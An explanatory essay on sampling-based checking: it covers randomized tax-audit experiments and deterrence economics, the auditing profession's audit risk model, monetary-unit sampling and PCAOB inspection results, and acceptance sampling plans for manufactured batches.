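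The row for self-employment income helps test whether self-employed people evade more because they are less honest. If that were the main reason, they would also cheat on payments that a client has reported to SKAT, and they hardly do. Kleven and colleagues also compared how well different facts about a person predicted a correction. Facts from the tax return, mainly the presence and size of self-reported income, explained 17.1% of the variation. Sex, age, marriage, church membership, home ownership, place of residence and type of employer together explained 2.1%. Women and church members were a little less likely to need a correction.

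SKAT randomised the audits but not the third-party reporting, so the experiment can't prove that reporting makes people comply. Tax withholding could be part of the cause, for example, since employers who report wages often withhold tax too. But withholding seems to matter less than the report itself, because the evasion rate was still only 2.1% where third parties reported income without withholding tax.

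High tax rates were a weak explanation for cheating. In the basic model, the tax rate has no effect on evasion because the fine is proportional to the tax evaded, so the rate cancels out. In Denmark, the marginal rate rose from 49% to 62% at the threshold for the top bracket, and almost five times as many self-employed people reported an income right at that threshold as in the income bands around it. Most of this clustering remained after examiners corrected the returns, so people mainly used legal means to stay below the higher rate.

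### How third-party reporting changes the model

The basic model treats the chance of getting caught as a fixed number. Kleven and colleagues let it rise with the amount hidden. Let *e* be the tax a person evades and *p*(*e*) the chance that the agency finds out, in which case it finds everything. Her expected gain is *e* × [1 − *p*(*e*)(1 + *f*)]. She does best where one more dollar of evasion adds nothing to this gain, which gives the condition

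*p*(1 + *f*)(1 + *ε*) = 1.

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the chance of getting caught rises when she evades 1% more. If *ε* is zero, this reduces to the basic model. With *p* = 1% and *f* = 75%, she stops increasing her evasion only where *ε* is about 56, which means that evading 1% more would raise her chance of getting caught by about 56%.

Many people face such a point. An electrician might earn $95,000 in wages and $5,000 in cash from weekend jobs. If she hides the cash, her risk of being caught is perhaps 1%. If she also leaves out some of her wages, the agency's computer checks will almost certainly detect it. If she is purely selfish, she therefore hides the cash and reports all her wages. The agency sees 95% compliance, even though audits are rare, fines are small and she feels no guilt about cheating.

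This explains why overall evasion is low, but not why people declare so much of their self-reported income. The selfish electrician would hide nearly all her cash income, while the Danish examiners accepted about 84% of the positive income that people reported on their own. Some of this gap must be evasion that the examiners missed, and some arises because certain self-reported income leaves traces that make it risky to hide, but honesty could still explain much of the rest.

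### What the audits and letters changed

A year after the audits, people in the audited half had raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than people in the other half. This was 45% of what the examiners had added to their income the year before. The tax they owed rose by 1,377 kroner, or 55% of the earlier correction. Self-reported income made up 91% of the increase in reported income, and the effect on third-party-reported income was too small to tell apart from zero.

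Kleven and colleagues think the audited taxpayers came to expect a higher chance of getting caught. SKAT's procedure encouraged that belief, because examiners contacted people only if they suspected hidden income or a false deduction. People whose returns looked fine usually didn't learn of the audit. Earlier studies of American audits had not found a significant effect on later returns. In the random research audits, though, the IRS told people it had picked them by chance, which gave them little reason to expect another audit.

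The letters had a smaller effect. Without a letter, 13.4% of employees changed the net income on their pre-filled return. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all the extra changes were upward. The letter with a certain audit had about twice the effect of the one with a 50% chance. This is roughly what we would expect if people otherwise assumed an audit rate near the normal 4.2%, since the two letters would then have raised the perceived probability by about 96 and 46 percentage points.

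The letters went only to employees, most of whom had little to hide, and even a certain audit might not uncover cash income. This may help explain why a threat as strong as an announced audit produced an increase of only 1.65 points. The letters worked mainly on people SKAT had not audited the year before. In that group, 17.8% more people than usual changed their net income, while most of the effects on the previously audited group were not statistically significant. The amounts of the changes varied too much to give a clear answer, so Kleven and colleagues measured how many people changed their returns. The letter results therefore don't show how much money the threats brought in.

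### High earners in Minnesota

Minnesota had tried similar letters more than a decade earlier. In January 1995, the state's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would closely examine their state and federal returns for 1994, and might look at earlier years if it found irregularities (Coleman 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). The department then compared the change in their reported income and state tax since 1993 with the change in a control group.

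People with low and middle incomes reported more income and paid more tax. The increases were generally larger among those with business income who paid estimated tax, an advance payment on income that has no tax withheld. Some small groups reported up to $8,000 more income. So far this fits the Danish results, since the people with the best opportunities to hide income responded most.

People with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Coleman calls their reaction mixed, with little net effect on the tax they paid. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) analysed the experiment in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* and found that high earners' reported income fell sharply compared with the control group. They suggest that a wealthy taxpayer may see an audit as a negotiation and report a low income because she expects to settle somewhere between her figure and the examiner's.

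That idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Kleven and colleagues note that the fall among high-income taxpayers was not statistically significant. Simulations before the experiment had shown that a sample of about 1,600 taxpayers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in tax paid. With 700, the rise would have to be 10% to be detected as reliably. The department then divided its 1,724 taxpayers into six groups by income and risk. High incomes also change a lot from year to year.

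The department also tested whether moral appeals work. It sent about 20,000 people a letter explaining how the state spends taxes on schools, health care and snow removal. This letter had no clear effect. In a second letter, it told another 20,000 people that most people pay what they owe and that a few deliberate cheats are responsible for most unpaid tax. Coleman reports that the second letter modestly increased reported income and tax. But a later analysis by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, which Kleven and colleagues cite, found that moral appeals did not affect compliance. Coleman also notes that some recipients may have taken the letters for a hidden audit threat.

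### How long the effect of an audit lasts

Denmark's results cover only one year after the audits. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw followed British taxpayers for longer, using more than 53,000 random audits. Audited people reported more tax for about five years. The effect lasted longest for stable kinds of income. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour. The extra tax reported in later years came to about one and a half times what the audits themselves brought in.

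These British results suggest a different explanation from the Danish one, because fear of another audit should affect all kinds of income in much the same way. Advani and his co-authors argue that an audit gives the agency information it can use later. Once an examiner has found a landlord's second flat, leaving its rent off next year's return would raise questions. Freelance income varies so much that last year's figure soon stops being a useful comparison. A letter can't produce this effect because it gives the agency no new information about the taxpayer.

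Audits can also make people less honest. In a laboratory experiment by Kasper and Alm, *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, players complied more after an audit that uncovered much of their hidden income and less after one that uncovered little. Someone who hides $10,000 and sees the examiner find only $1,000 learns that hiding income works. This may happen often, since the IRS assumes in its estimates that its examiners miss about half of individual underreporting. The reactions were strongest among relatively compliant players, which doesn't match the British finding that only people with errors reacted. Players in a game may not behave as they would with their own taxes.

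Audits can have a different adverse effect on American companies. Jason DeBacker and co-authors found in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (2015) that corporations reduced their taxes more aggressively for a few years after an IRS audit, then abruptly pulled back. The researchers interpret this as strategic behavior by companies that expect some years to pass before the next audit. If so, the IRS could limit the effect by making the timing of its audits harder to predict.

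### Do people respond to the stated odds?

In the basic model, people should respond to the audit probability stated in a letter, and the Danish employees seemed to do so. But their letters gave only two probabilities, 50% and 100%, both far above any normal audit rate. An experiment in Uruguay tested how small and medium-sized firms that pay value added tax respond to more ordinary odds. The tax agency sent letters to more than 20,000 firms, some with truthful information about audit probabilities and fines that varied at random from firm to firm.

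In Uruguay, letters that mentioned audits made firms pay more tax, but firms told of a higher audit probability didn't pay noticeably more than firms told of a lower one. The researchers compared audits to scarecrows, which frighten birds without the birds calculating any risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Danish results. A person may react differently to a certain audit and a 50% chance of one, yet react the same way to 5% and 15%. The Uruguayan range is more relevant to an agency that can audit only a few percent of returns. In that range, reminding people that audits exist may achieve about as much as moderately increasing their number, at least until people notice that few audits happen.

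### What an audit earns

Audits bring in much more relative to their cost when their effect on later tax returns is counted. William Boning, Nathaniel Hendren and co-authors calculated in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023) that each dollar the IRS spent auditing returns for 2010 to 2014 initially brought in $2.17. Using random audits, they estimated that the extra tax the same people paid in later years came to at least three times the initial revenue. With that included, an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners yielded more than $12, compared with about $5 for people below the median.

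The total still excludes people who pay more because they hear about somebody else's audit, so it measures only part of deterrence. The comparison between rich and poor also depends on costs. Audits of high earners cost more, but the extra revenue more than covered the difference.

### Certain punishment or severe punishment

The evidence so far has mostly been about the chance of an audit, but in Becker's model the size of the fine matters equally. A 1% chance of a $10,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average, so they should deter a risk-neutral offender equally. The second policy needs ten times as many audits. An agency that believed the model would therefore audit very rarely and set enormous fines.

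Research on crime doesn't support that policy. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that a greater chance of getting caught deters people more than a harsher punishment does, and that making long prison sentences longer has little deterrent effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, also found stronger evidence that more police deter crime than that harsher sentences do. Most of these studies deal with police and prisons, and a tax fine is a different kind of punishment. The Danish experiment can't show whether the same is true for taxes, because SKAT varied the probability of an audit but not the fines.

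Becker saw that the two policies deter equally only if people are neutral toward risk. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the rare $10,000 fine more than the frequent $1,000 one, while someone who enjoys risk will fear it less. If raising the chance of punishment deters offenders more than raising its severity, Becker's theory implies that they enjoy risk. One simpler explanation is that people tend to give less weight to the distant future, so the twentieth year of a prison sentence may hardly matter to someone deciding whether to commit a crime today.

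Fines also have a practical limit, since people can't pay more than they have. If the audit probability is 0.1%, the fine would have to be $999,000 to deter someone from evading $1,000 in tax. If she owns only $201,000, her expected loss is at most $201, well below the $1,000 she stands to gain. Officials and courts may also hesitate to ruin someone over what could be an honest mistake. If people expect this, the fine set by law will deter them less than the model predicts.

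Beliefs are probably the most important difference for a tax agency. Becker's calculation assumes that people know the odds of an audit, but most taxpayers have to guess them from their own experience and what others tell them. If the chance of an audit is 1% a year, about two thirds of people will never be audited in a 40-year working life. At 10% a year, fewer than 2% will escape. If an agency audits rarely and punishes harshly, many taxpayers will therefore have no experience of an audit and may not believe the threat.

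## How accountants decide how much to check: the audit risk model and sampling by value

Most taxpayers rarely or never face an audit, but a company listed on a stock exchange has to hire an auditor every year. A large company may record millions of transactions, and its auditor can closely examine only a small part of them. Accountants call the whole examination an audit and the check of a single invoice or balance a test, so a test is the counterpart of auditing one tax return. Their standards include a formula that links the number of tests to the risk of missing something important.

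### What an auditor promises

At the end of an audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's financial statements are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if investors or lenders who knew about it might reasonably make a different decision. To set a threshold, auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, or $700,000 for a company that earns $14 million before tax. A much smaller error can still be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit.

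The auditor promises reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. This definition appears in the international standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, reissued by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025). Under the standard, auditors acknowledge that they are more likely to miss fraud than honest error. Fraud by managers is harder to find than fraud by other employees, because managers can often alter the records or override the company's safeguards.

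For each account, the auditor also sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest error she will accept there. It is usually lower than the figure for the company as a whole. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international sampling standard, explains that the lower limit allows for small misstatements in several accounts adding up to a material one, and for misstatements the auditor doesn't find.

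### The audit risk model

The formula for deciding how much testing an account needs is

AR = IR × CR × DR.

- AR is audit risk, the probability that the account contains a misstatement above the tolerable amount and the auditor fails to detect it.
- IR is inherent risk, the probability that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls.
- CR is control risk, the probability that the company's controls, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent or correct it.
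- DR is detection risk, the probability that the auditor's tests miss it as well.

The auditor decides how much audit risk to accept and judges the inherent and control risks. She then solves for detection risk, which depends on her own work:

DR = AR / (IR × CR).

Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. She believes the controls would catch a large misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50%. She can then accept a detection risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 10%. If she didn't rely on the controls at all, she could accept only 5% and would need more tests.

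The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, uses a longer version of the audit risk model in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. This version splits detection risk into two factors because auditors both test single items and look for odd patterns, such as sales that have grown much faster than shipping costs. If the search for odd patterns would miss a large misstatement half the time, auditors can accept a 20% risk that the tests of single items miss it, instead of 10%.

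### Drawing dollars instead of customers

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million. If an auditor picked customers at random, one who owes $300,000 would be no more likely to be checked than one who owes $50. In monetary-unit sampling, she picks individual dollars instead and checks the whole balance each one belongs to. Every dollar has the same chance of being picked, so she is more likely to check larger balances.

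With a detection risk of 5%, she could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the tolerable misstatement by 3.0, a factor that depends on the detection risk. The result, $166,667, is the sampling interval.
2. List the customers and keep a running total of what they owe.
3. Choose a random dollar within the first interval, say number 100,000, and then take every 166,667th dollar after it.
4. Check the balances that contain the selected dollars, for instance by asking the customers what they owe.

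The list might begin like this:

| Customer | Balance | Position in the running total | Selected dollars | Chance of selection before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90,000 | 1–90,000 | None | 54% |
| B | $240,000 | 90,001–330,000 | 100,000 and 266,667 | 100% |
| C | $20,000 | 330,001–350,000 | None | 12% |
| D | $100,000 | 350,001–450,000 | 433,334 | 60% |
| E | $5,000 | 450,001–455,000 | None | 3% |

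Any balance larger than the interval is certain to be selected. The whole list yields about 60 selected dollars but fewer than 60 customers, because some balances contain more than one selected dollar.

### Why about 60 tests are enough

If the account is overstated by exactly $500,000, then 5% of its recorded dollars are false. With dollars in place of items, the formula for finding at least one fault gives 59 draws for a 95% chance of hitting a false one. Auditors often use an easier approximation for the chance that *n* random dollars are all genuine, e^(−0.05*n*). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

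0.05 × *n* = −ln 0.05 = 3.0, so *n* = 60.

For a detection risk of 10%, −ln 0.10 = 2.3, so *n* = 2.3 / 0.05 = 46. The factors 3.0 and 2.3 are how many false dollars the auditor should expect in her sample if the misstatement is exactly the most she can tolerate. If the expected number is three, she has a 5% chance of drawing none.

This calculation covers the hardest case, in which each false dollar belongs to an entirely fictitious balance. If the company had instead added the $500,000 by doubling some customers' true balances, the misstated balances would make up 10% of the recorded dollars, and the auditor would be more likely to select one.

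The table below combines these factors with the risk levels in the PCAOB's standard. Audit risk is 5% and inherent risk 100% throughout.

| Control risk | Risk that comparisons and other tests miss the misstatement | Risk allowed for the sample | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 46 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 14 |

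The number of tests depends on the ratio of the book value to the tolerable misstatement, not on the number of customers. A $20 million account with the same $500,000 limit would therefore need about 120 tests.

### From one error to the whole account

Suppose customer D owes only $80,000. The error is 20% of the recorded balance, so the auditor assumes that 20% of the whole interval is misstated, or 0.20 × $166,667 = $33,333. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator from the tax audits gives the same figure, because it divides the $20,000 error by D's 0.60 chance of selection. For a balance as large as B's, which was certain to be selected, the auditor counts only the actual error.

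The $33,333 is her best estimate, but she needs to know how large the misstatement might be. If the sample had contained no errors, the upper limit at a 5% risk would have been 3.0 × $166,667, or $500,000. One entirely false dollar would raise the factor from 3.0 to 4.74, because a sample in which she should expect 4.74 false dollars has a 5% chance of containing one or none. D's selected dollar was only 20% false, so she adds a fifth of the increase, or 0.20 × 1.74 × $166,667 = $58,000. The upper limit becomes $558,000, which is more than she can tolerate.

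A sample of 60 therefore leaves no room for even one modest error. An auditor who expects a few errors starts with a larger sample. If she finds one unexpectedly, she can test more items or ask the company to investigate and correct the account. Under the IAASA standard, she may leave D's error out of the projection as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made her highly certain that it does not represent the rest of the account.

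Monetary-unit sampling is much worse at catching amounts that are recorded too low. If a company records a $100,000 debt as $1,000, the debt is a hundredth as likely to be selected as it would be if recorded correctly, and a debt missing from the books can't be selected at all. To find missing purchases, the auditor has to start from a different list, such as payments the company made after year-end. The PCAOB gives the same advice for missing sales, which the auditor can look for by starting from shipping documents.

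### Sampling controls and sampling by judgment

Before the auditor can set control risk at 50%, she has to test whether employees carried out the controls she relies on. Each payment either has the required approval or lacks it, so she uses attribute sampling, which counts failures, called deviations, and ignores the amounts. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items. She may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. If she finds two or more deviations, she may conclude that the risk is too high.

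If the true deviation rate is 5%, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing no deviations, a 19% chance of containing at most one, and a 42% chance of containing at most two. A missing approval doesn't prove that the payment was wrong, so the auditor learns how far she can trust the control but still has to test the amounts.

The standards accept both statistical and non-statistical methods for either kind of sample. Statistical sampling involves extra costs for training and design. In non-statistical sampling, auditors may choose the sample size by judgment and pick items haphazardly, which means following no fixed procedure but trying to avoid any pattern. The PCAOB says a properly designed non-statistical sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. That seems a sensible safeguard, but it applies only to the number of items. A person who picks invoices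 by hand may avoid the thick files without noticing, and no formula can measure the resulting error.

### Tests the client can't predict

A client that has been through several audits may know that the auditor always visits the same two warehouses and never looks at balances below $10,000. The revised international fraud standard therefore requires auditors to vary what, when and how much they test in ways the client can't foresee. The revision applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, but the version it replaces contains a similar rule. An auditor could arrive at a third warehouse unannounced or test a few balances that are normally too small to matter. The PCAOB's own fraud standard, AS 2401, gives surprise cash counts as another example.

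Some fraud tests are compulsory, however safe the company looks. Auditors must examine journal entries, the bookkeeping records through which a manager could move an expense or invent a sale, and must include entries from the end of the reporting period. They must also presume from the start that the company might misstate its revenue. These targeted tests can find fraud that random sampling would probably miss, but managers can anticipate them, so auditors also need some tests that managers don't expect.

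### Objections to the model

The most basic objection is that the risks in the formula are not independent. A manager who inflates sales may also override the controls and forge the documents that the auditor checks. Suppose half of all large misstatements are honest mistakes, which the controls always catch, and half are frauds, which they never catch. Control risk averages 50%. Suppose the auditor's tests would miss 2% of the mistakes and 18% of the frauds, or 10% on average. The formula gives a 50% × 10% = 5% chance that a misstatement survives. But only frauds get past the controls, and the auditor misses 18% of those, so the true chance is 50% × 18% = 9%.

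The PCAOB describes the model as a planning aid that some auditors find useful, not as a formula that includes every factor. That is a fair defense of using it to compare accounts, since an auditor should do more work where controls are weak. It also means that the 5% is a planning figure and doesn't measure the share of misstated accounts that auditors miss.

Auditors also judge the risks instead of measuring them. In the table above, an auditor can reduce her sample from 60 to 32 by deciding that the controls work half the time and that her comparisons would catch half of the errors the controls miss. Both judgments may be right, but she has no record of past failures from which to calculate either percentage, and a lower estimate of risk means less work for her.

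Critics also complain that auditors tend to use small samples. They can point to *Audit Sampling Research* (2013), a review by Elder and colleagues, and *Behind the Numbers* (2015), in which Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed the sampling policies of large firms. With 25 tests in the $10 million account, the chance of missing a $500,000 overstatement made up of fictitious balances would be about 28%. Auditors can reply that a sample is only one part of their evidence, and that 14 tests are enough where controls are excellent. A small sample is therefore worrying mainly when the other evidence is weak, and an outsider can't tell whether it is from the sample's size.

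Sampling can catch fraud even when the fraud isn't spread at random, so another common objection to it is only partly right. The auditor draws her dollars at random, so her chance of hitting a false one doesn't depend on how the fraudster has arranged them. A single fictitious balance of $500,000 is larger than the sampling interval, so it is certain to be selected. If the fraudster splits it into 500 balances of $1,000, the sample of 60 still has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

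But she may fail to recognise it. If forged papers deceive her half the time, her chance of missing the fraud rises from 5% to about 22%. A fraudster can also leave debts out of the books or keep each false amount below what the auditor tolerates in that account. More random tests would help if the forged papers sometimes fail to convince her, but they wouldn't reveal a debt that isn't in the books.

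### What inspectors find in finished audits

The PCAOB inspects completed audits and publishes the results. The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. The Big Four firms in the table (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The rates come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

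| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Deficiencies are more common outside the largest firms. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvements in largest audit firms*. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was still 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

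A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. At Deloitte and KPMG, inspectors' findings in 2025 did not lead any client to restate its accounts to correct a material misstatement. One PwC client with a deficient audit did restate its accounts, but for reasons unrelated to the inspection. This is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public reports but not its books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were right.

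The rates also don't describe the average audit. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because they seemed risky and 12 at random, and a special team picked four to study current topics. The figures for KPMG and PwC are the same. Across the three firms, 16 of the 17 deficient audits were among those chosen as risky, so at most one of the 36 random picks was deficient. If every audit had an equal chance of being among those 36, the true deficiency rate for these firms could still be as high as about one in eight. As with tax returns, the targeted checks found most of the faults, and there were too few random checks to estimate the overall rate precisely.

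Few of the findings directly concern sampling. For each deficiency, the inspectors cite the standard it most directly breaches. Of the 41 citations in the 2025 reports on Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, one was to the sampling standard and 23 were to the standard on auditing internal controls. Over three years, 7 of 292 citations were to the sampling standard. The PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG lists five of those seven, and the PCAOB (2026) report on PwC lists none.

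The single citation in 2025 illustrates the objection about judged risks. Deloitte had relied on a client's controls over revenue without testing any control over the accuracy of the prices used in some business units. As a result, it set the allowed risk for its sample too high and the sample was too small. Checking only the sampling arithmetic would not have revealed the error. Weak evidence about controls probably leads to samples that are too small more often than the low number of citations suggests, although the reports don't allow an estimate.

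### Did the audits improve or did the inspectors relax?

The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY attributes its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte mentions its use of AI. The firms have an interest in giving these explanations, but the explanations may be true. The rates at BDO and Grant Thornton also fell sharply.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and the article puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a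 year earlier they all had the same date. This might mean some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings, but the process is secret and the article calls the idea speculative.

The odds rule out luck only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years. At KPMG and PwC, they picked the same number of risky audits and the same number of random ones each year, but the risky ones may have been easier in 2025, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable over time. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, interprets the fall as meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The published rates cannot show whether audits improved, because more lenient inspections would also lower them. A second team could re-inspect some of the same audits without knowing the first results, to show whether inspectors had started to overlook deficiencies.

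### Testing every transaction

Many companies now keep records that software can check in full. An auditor can match every sale with an order, a delivery and a payment, so for that test she no longer risks picking a sample that looks better than the rest. She can also find rare faults that a sample of 60 would almost certainly miss, such as one false invoice in 100,000.

She then has to decide what to do with the exceptions. If a company made 2 million sales and the software can't match 0.5% of them, she has 10,000 to explain. Most may be harmless, such as deliveries that arrived in two parts. She can have the software flag only larger mismatches, but then she has to justify the cutoff. She can also check a sample of the exceptions, but then she is estimating again. With the software, limited staff forces her to choose which exceptions to investigate instead of which transactions to check.

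The PCAOB amended its rules on such technology-assisted analysis in 2024. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' first audits under them will finish in early 2027. When an auditor uses software to select items to investigate further, she has to consider whether they indicate a misstatement, a failed control or a risk she had overlooked. She must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outsiders and gave her. If she uses one analysis for two purposes, such as testing a control and testing an amount, it has to meet the requirements for both.

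The PCAOB notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, because the procedure is unsuitable or she doesn't recognise the misstatement when she sees it. Some important figures, such as a bank's estimate of how many borrowers will fail to repay, can't be matched with documents.

Recent inspections suggest that the quality of the data may be a bigger problem than the number of tests. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common deficiencies in 2025 involved estimates and the testing of data or reports the auditors relied on. In one audit, Deloitte tested customer discounts with a report the client had produced, without checking that the report was accurate. An auditor who runs a whole year's sales through software depends even more on the client's data, and an error in the original file can affect every result.

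Inspectors haven't yet shown whether whole-population tests find more misstatements than good samples do. Their 2025 reports on the large firms don't separate audits that used such tests from audits that didn't, so EY's and Deloitte's lower deficiency rates don't answer the question. Two teams could usefully examine the same accounts, one checking a sample and the other testing every item with software, and compare the misstatements they found and the hours they spent.

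## Accepting or rejecting a batch: sampling plans in manufacturing

An accountant has to say how far a client's accounts may be wrong, but a factory that buys parts often only has to decide whether to accept a delivery or send it back. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, developed a statistical method for making this decision, called acceptance sampling. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook by the US standards institute, reports that the American military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet meant firing it, so the military could not test every bullet it planned to ship, but shipping them all untested could have sent duds to the front.

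The wartime tables grew into a military standard, MIL-STD-105, which buyers throughout the western world adopted. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1995, but civilian standards still include its tables. The main international one is ISO 2859-1. Its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), replaced the 1999 version in January 2026. Vandenbemden (2026), who traces the standard back to MIL-STD-105, complained in April that ISO's editors had introduced several errors into the approved text. ISO lists "data or records" among the things the standard covers, so it isn't limited to manufactured goods.

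### A sample of 80 parts

In a single sampling plan, the inspector draws *n* items at random and accepts the batch if at most *c* of them are defective. For a batch of 501 to 1,200 parts, a buyer who considers 1% defective acceptable would normally use *n* = 80 and *c* = 2. If a share *p* of the parts is defective and the batch is much larger than the sample, the probability of acceptance is

(1 − *p*)^80 + 80*p*(1 − *p*)^79 + 3,160*p*²(1 − *p*)^78.

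The terms are the chances of drawing no defective parts, exactly one and exactly two. There are 3,160 ways to choose two parts out of 80. At *p* = 1% the terms are 44.8%, 36.2% and 14.4%, so the batch passes about 95% of the time. At *p* = 5% they are 1.7%, 7.0% and 14.5%, so it passes about 23% of the time. Repeating the calculation for other defect rates gives the operating characteristic curve, shown in the table below.

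| Share of the batch that is defective | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 6.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |

Buyer and supplier usually negotiate over two points on this curve. The first is the acceptable quality level (AQL), the defect rate the buyer is prepared to receive regularly, here 1%. The producer's risk is the chance, here about 5%, that the inspector rejects a batch with exactly that defect rate. The second point is a defect rate the buyer would find unacceptable, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a batch that bad is accepted. If she names 6.5%, her risk is 10%. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives 1% to 20% as the typical range for both risks.

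A batch worse than the AQL can therefore still pass. With an AQL of 1%, a batch with 2% defective items passes 78% of the time. The share of accepted batches that are bad depends on what the supplier sends, so the buyer can't work it out from the consumer's risk alone. If every batch has 6.5% defective items, a tenth of the batches will pass, and all of those will be bad.

The curve depends mainly on the number of parts in the sample and hardly at all on the share of the batch they make up. Checking 10% of every batch and rejecting the batch if any defect is found therefore gives protection that varies widely with batch size. If 2% of the parts are defective, a batch of 100 would pass 81% of the time and a batch of 1,000 would pass 12% of the time.

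### What the buyer receives in the long run

Inspectors often check every part of a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. This limits how bad the parts can be on average after inspection, whatever the supplier sends. NIST gives the average outgoing defect rate as

*Pₐ* × *p* × (*N* − *n*)/*N*,

where *Pₐ* is the chance of acceptance and *N* the size of the batch. With batches of 1,000 and the 80-part plan, it is 0.9% when the supplier sends 1% defective and about 0.1% when the supplier sends 10%, because inspectors then sort nearly every batch. The worst case lies in between. A supplier who sends about 2.8% defective leaves the buyer with about 1.6%, the highest figure this plan allows.

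The sorting takes a lot of work if the parts are poor. When 1% of parts are defective, inspectors examine an average of 123 per batch, including the occasional full check. At 5%, the average rises to 788. ASTM, an American standards body, advises buyers to study past results before replacing full inspection with sampling, because sampling saves money only if most batches will pass.

### Stopping early

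An inspector who finds five defective parts among the first ten of 80 doesn't need to check the other 70. Double sampling therefore starts with a smaller sample. The inspector accepts the batch if that sample has very few defects, rejects it if it has very many, and draws a second sample only if the result falls in between.

Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on military problems during the war, took the idea to its limit with a sequential test, in which the inspector decides after every part whether to accept the batch, reject it or go on. Let *p*₀ be the acceptable defect rate, *p*₁ the unacceptable one, *α* the producer's risk and *β* the consumer's risk. The inspector keeps a score that starts at zero. A defective part adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀), and a good part adds ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is a small negative number. She rejects the batch when the score reaches ln((1 − *β*)/*α*)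 and accepts it when the score falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)).

Setting *p*₀ = 1%, *p*₁ = 6.5%, *α* = 5% and *β* = 10% gives roughly the same protection as the 80-part plan. Each defective part then adds 1.87 to the running total, and each good part subtracts 0.057. The inspector rejects the batch if the total reaches 2.89 and accepts it if the total falls to −2.25. She therefore accepts if the first 40 parts are all good, or if only one of the first 74 is defective. She rejects if two of the first 16 parts are defective, or three of the first 50.

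Wald's approximate formula gives an average sample of 53 parts for batches with 1% defective and 35 for batches with 6.5%. The true averages are somewhat higher, because one defective part can push the score well past the limit. The saving is smallest for batches of middling quality, whose score may stay between the limits for a long time, so inspectors usually set a maximum number of parts. They also can't predict how much work each day will bring, which is one reason single plans remain the most common.

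In skip-lot sampling, inspectors check only a fraction of the batches from a supplier with a good record and skip the rest. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds a procedure for this. It sets requirements that the supplier and the product must first meet, and gives methods for randomly choosing which batches to inspect.

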